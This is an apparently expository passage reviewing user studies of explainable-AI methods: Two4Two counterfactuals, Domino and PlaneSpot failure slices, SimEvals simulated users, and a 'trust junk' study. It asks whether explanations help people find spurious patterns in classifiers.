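Sixt and colleagues built Two4Two, which generates pictures of two invented animals, each made from eight blocks. Using invented animals has the advantage that people have no prior expectations about them. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has it moved outwards. Within a narrow range of ambiguous leg positions, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Where the leg position was clear, they made the blocks of Peekies mostly cubic and those of Stretchies mostly round. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

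Because the generator can change one attribute at a time, they could measure what the trained network relied on:

| Attribute | Labels that changed | Share of the score's change explained by the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending (posture) | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The flip rates for shape and bending are almost the same, but rounder blocks tended to push the score one way, while bending pushed it either way at random. So even here, counting changed labels isn't enough to establish the "right answer" that shape matters and posture doesn't.

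Each participant saw one of three explanations. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's score. This is example-based explanation in the form that compares high scores with low ones. The second group saw counterfactuals from an invertible network, which can turn its internal activations φ(*x*) back into an exact picture:

*x*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*x*) + α*w*)

Here *w* contains the final layer's weights, and α sets how far the score moves. The other participants saw five automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

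The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees, trained them with three short videos, and excluded those whose written answers suggested they had copied text or badly misunderstood the task. The remaining 192 marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Correct answers | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
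|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant. But counterfactuals helped more people find the colour pattern, the subtler of the two patterns that carried real information about the label. Many people using the grid expected every picture to support a hypothesis, and gave up on colour as soon as they saw a blue Stretchy.

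Counterfactuals also had a drawback: they changed the background colour very slightly, by an average of 0.045 on a scale where leg position changed by 0.662. Twenty-one people noticed, and 12 of them concluded that the model used the background. SCE, which resets parts of the picture to their original pixels, should cause less unintended change, but Bender and colleagues didn't test what people concluded from it.

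The concept group did much worse than guessing. Many participants had expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and on its own, but the highlighted regions covered whole animals, where colour, shape and posture overlap. This result concerns discovered concepts, which the viewer has to name. TCAV starts from concepts that already have names, and it did best among the warned participants in the 2022 experiment with dogs.

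The grid isn't reliable either. In a preliminary study with the same grid, 49% of 43 people were right about colour. An earlier version of the work, *Two4Two* (2021), tested a similar display on 30 people with a different pair of planted patterns. The colour pattern was found by 43% of them and the rotation pattern by 47%. The researchers wanted patterns that were hard to see, so that better methods could show an improvement.

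### Describing where a detector fails

The closest experiment for performance-based explanations is by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They trained a ResNet18 on COCO without planting any patterns, let people propose groups of photographs on which it did badly, and checked each proposal on other photographs.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of photographs in which the objects the model had missed were marked. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or, as a control, a random selection of errors. For each group, the student wrote a hypothesis, for example that the model does worse on broccoli on pizza. The researchers searched for photographs that matched the description, whether or not the model had got them right, and counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its average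 for that object. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Domino and PlaneSpot both produced groups whose photographs fitted the descriptions significantly better than random errors did, but only Domino led to significantly more correct hypotheses. Domino also did better than PlaneSpot on this measure, though not significantly, whereas PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blindspots in the automated tests by Plumb, Johnson and colleagues. Those tests measured whether a method recovers the right photographs, not whether a person then describes them correctly.

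Hypotheses that matched more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods had collected the images in a group that the classifier got wrong and left out those it got right, as in the example of the zebras with people.

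People also disagreed about what they saw. The three students who looked at each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Several participants asked to see more than the 20 photographs provided, and one wanted to retrieve others to test the label they had written. That request was reasonable, because only checking a hypothesis on new photographs showed whether it was right.

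### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a cheaper preliminary test called SimEvals. It trains a second model, the simulated user, on the information participants would see, together with the correct answers. If the simulated user can't learn to answer new questions, the explanation probably doesn't contain the necessary information.

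Suppose a simulated user has to distinguish the original illustrative model from the version that scores only clarity, on photographs where every racket beside a person is clear and 63 of 100 lone rackets are faint. A user given the accuracy for each group will be right half the time, because the two models have the same accuracies. With the person's Shapley value, measured against an empty image, it will always be right, because the value is 0.4 for one model and 0 for the other. This doesn't show whether people would draw the right conclusion from a coloured map of those values.

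Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks, none of which involved images. They took the human results for one task, predicting a model's output, from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, and recruited 20 people per explanation for the other two. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested Anchors, which gives if-then rules, and generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate effect for each feature.

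| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Say whether the training data had a fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
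| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Only the large gaps between explanations appear in both columns. On the second task, for example, SHAP comes second for simulated users and last for people. The percentages also differ. With SHAP, the simulated user always detected the faulty data, while people answered correctly about two thirds of the time. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

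Which explanations helped also depended on the task. LIME was the only one that helped people predict the effect of raising a feature, which makes sense because its coefficients describe such effects and Shapley values don't. SHAP and GAMs helped people detect the fault, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages, but LIME was not significantly better than predictions alone. This third task is the closest to finding a spurious pattern, since the answer concerns the whole model and people need to see many explanations together.

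Later work gives SimEvals limited support. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used the method to compare three explanation methods for fraud detection and found no significant difference between them, as did an existing user study. This agreement is weak support, since both comparisons could have missed a real difference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cautions that simulated users lack the cognitive biases that affect human decisions.

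### When more information hides the pattern

The explanations in the older experiments may have been too thin, but *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) suggests that adding more information can make matters worse. The study used a model built to predict that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everybody passes. The racket detector's accuracy needs the same caution, since a program that never finds a racket is right on 97% of COCO.

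Three groups, 83 people in all, each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw little else. Another also saw accuracy figures. The third saw those figures, charts of each candidate's grades and other features, and the three most similar candidates. The information was all correct, but none of it revealed the pattern. For example, the similar candidates came with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so they didn't show what the model does.

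People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and reported more satisfaction with the explanation. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully identified the rule, and only three people came close. The result shows that satisfaction with an explanation can rise while understanding falls. It doesn't show that a well-chosen chart would fail, because Correll and colleagues chose the material to mislead.

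Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had 698 people rank six written explanations of invented decisions, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation. Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, but for the refused loan they preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with a customer who got the loan. None of the participants had a model to investigate, so we can't tell from their preferences which explanation would have helped them find a hidden rule.

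Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make counterfactuals by correcting handwritten digits and doodles that a classifier had misclassified. People made larger changes than the algorithms that search for the smallest edit, and their pictures were closer to typical members of the correct class. Small edits may therefore seem odd to people as explanations, though a typical-looking picture isn't necessarily better for exposing a spurious pattern.

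Other recent studies measure different things. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people identified birds with interactive heatmaps, concepts and prototypes. Interaction gave them more control and helped them reach relevant information quickly, but it created new difficulties. The researchers recommend carefully chosen default views. For *DEXTER*, 100 people judged how well generated pictures matched the regions a classifier attends to, which tests the pictures rather than whether anyone discovers a pattern.

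*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that addresses the question more directly. Participants studied five predictions by a classifier, such as one that separates wolves from huskies and has a known bias, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants received explanations, and a control group received uninformative ones, because any picture beside the photograph might make people pay more attention. People predicted the classifier's answers less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

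### How rarely anyone tests explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 had terms in their title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 (0.7% of the total) reported one. Thirteen of the 128 didn't give the number of participants, and many tested little more than whether people found the method explainable.

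The figure is probably too low. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the phrase Sixt and colleagues use in their abstract. Suh and colleagues note that even if they missed nine in ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. Smaller surveys that examined papers individually found higher shares. One, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested explanations on users. Another, cited by Delaney and colleagues, found some form of user evaluation in 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals, but only about 7% compared competing methods. By any of these counts, most explanation methods reach users without evidence that they help.

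### Why the results don't give one ranking

None of the main experiments compares all five kinds of explanation:

| Experiment | Participants | Counterfactual | Attribution | Concept-based | Example-based | Performance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality testers, 2020 | 54 | | yes | | | |
| Tags, stripes and blur, 2022 | 200 | | yes | named | influential images | |
| Two4Two, 2022 | 192 | yes | | discovered | sorted grid | |
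| SimEvals, 2022 | 160 | | yes | | | |
| Discovered slices, 2023 | 15 | | | | | yes |

Combining rows can't fill the gaps, because the scores measure different things. The 84.5% for counterfactuals is the share of attributes that people judged correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The 73% for Domino is the share of free descriptions that passed a later check, where random errors gave 35%. A description of where a detector fails can also be correct without naming what the detector relies on.

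Two explanations of the same kind can perform very differently. Among concept-based explanations, named concepts gave the best result in one experiment, while discovered concepts gave the worst in another. Among example-based explanations, influential training images didn't help people judge a dog classifier, but pictures sorted by score helped people analyse Two4Two. These differences matter more than the category, so an overall judgement of either kind would hide them.

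The participants' preparation also differed. Sixt and colleagues' volunteers watched tutorials and had to pass tests on them. Johnson and colleagues' participants were students with experience in machine learning. Chen, Johnson and colleagues hired online workers, who practised on 15 questions with answers. Someone who has learned how to read a counterfactual may do better with it than a newcomer.

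Whether people find a pattern also depends on the pattern itself. Methods that find a hospital tag can miss a blur, and people who notice leg position can miss colour. A person in a tennis photograph is as easy to see as a hospital tag but doesn't look out of place, so a tester who sees an attribution map highlight the player might conclude that the detector has learned what tennis looks like.
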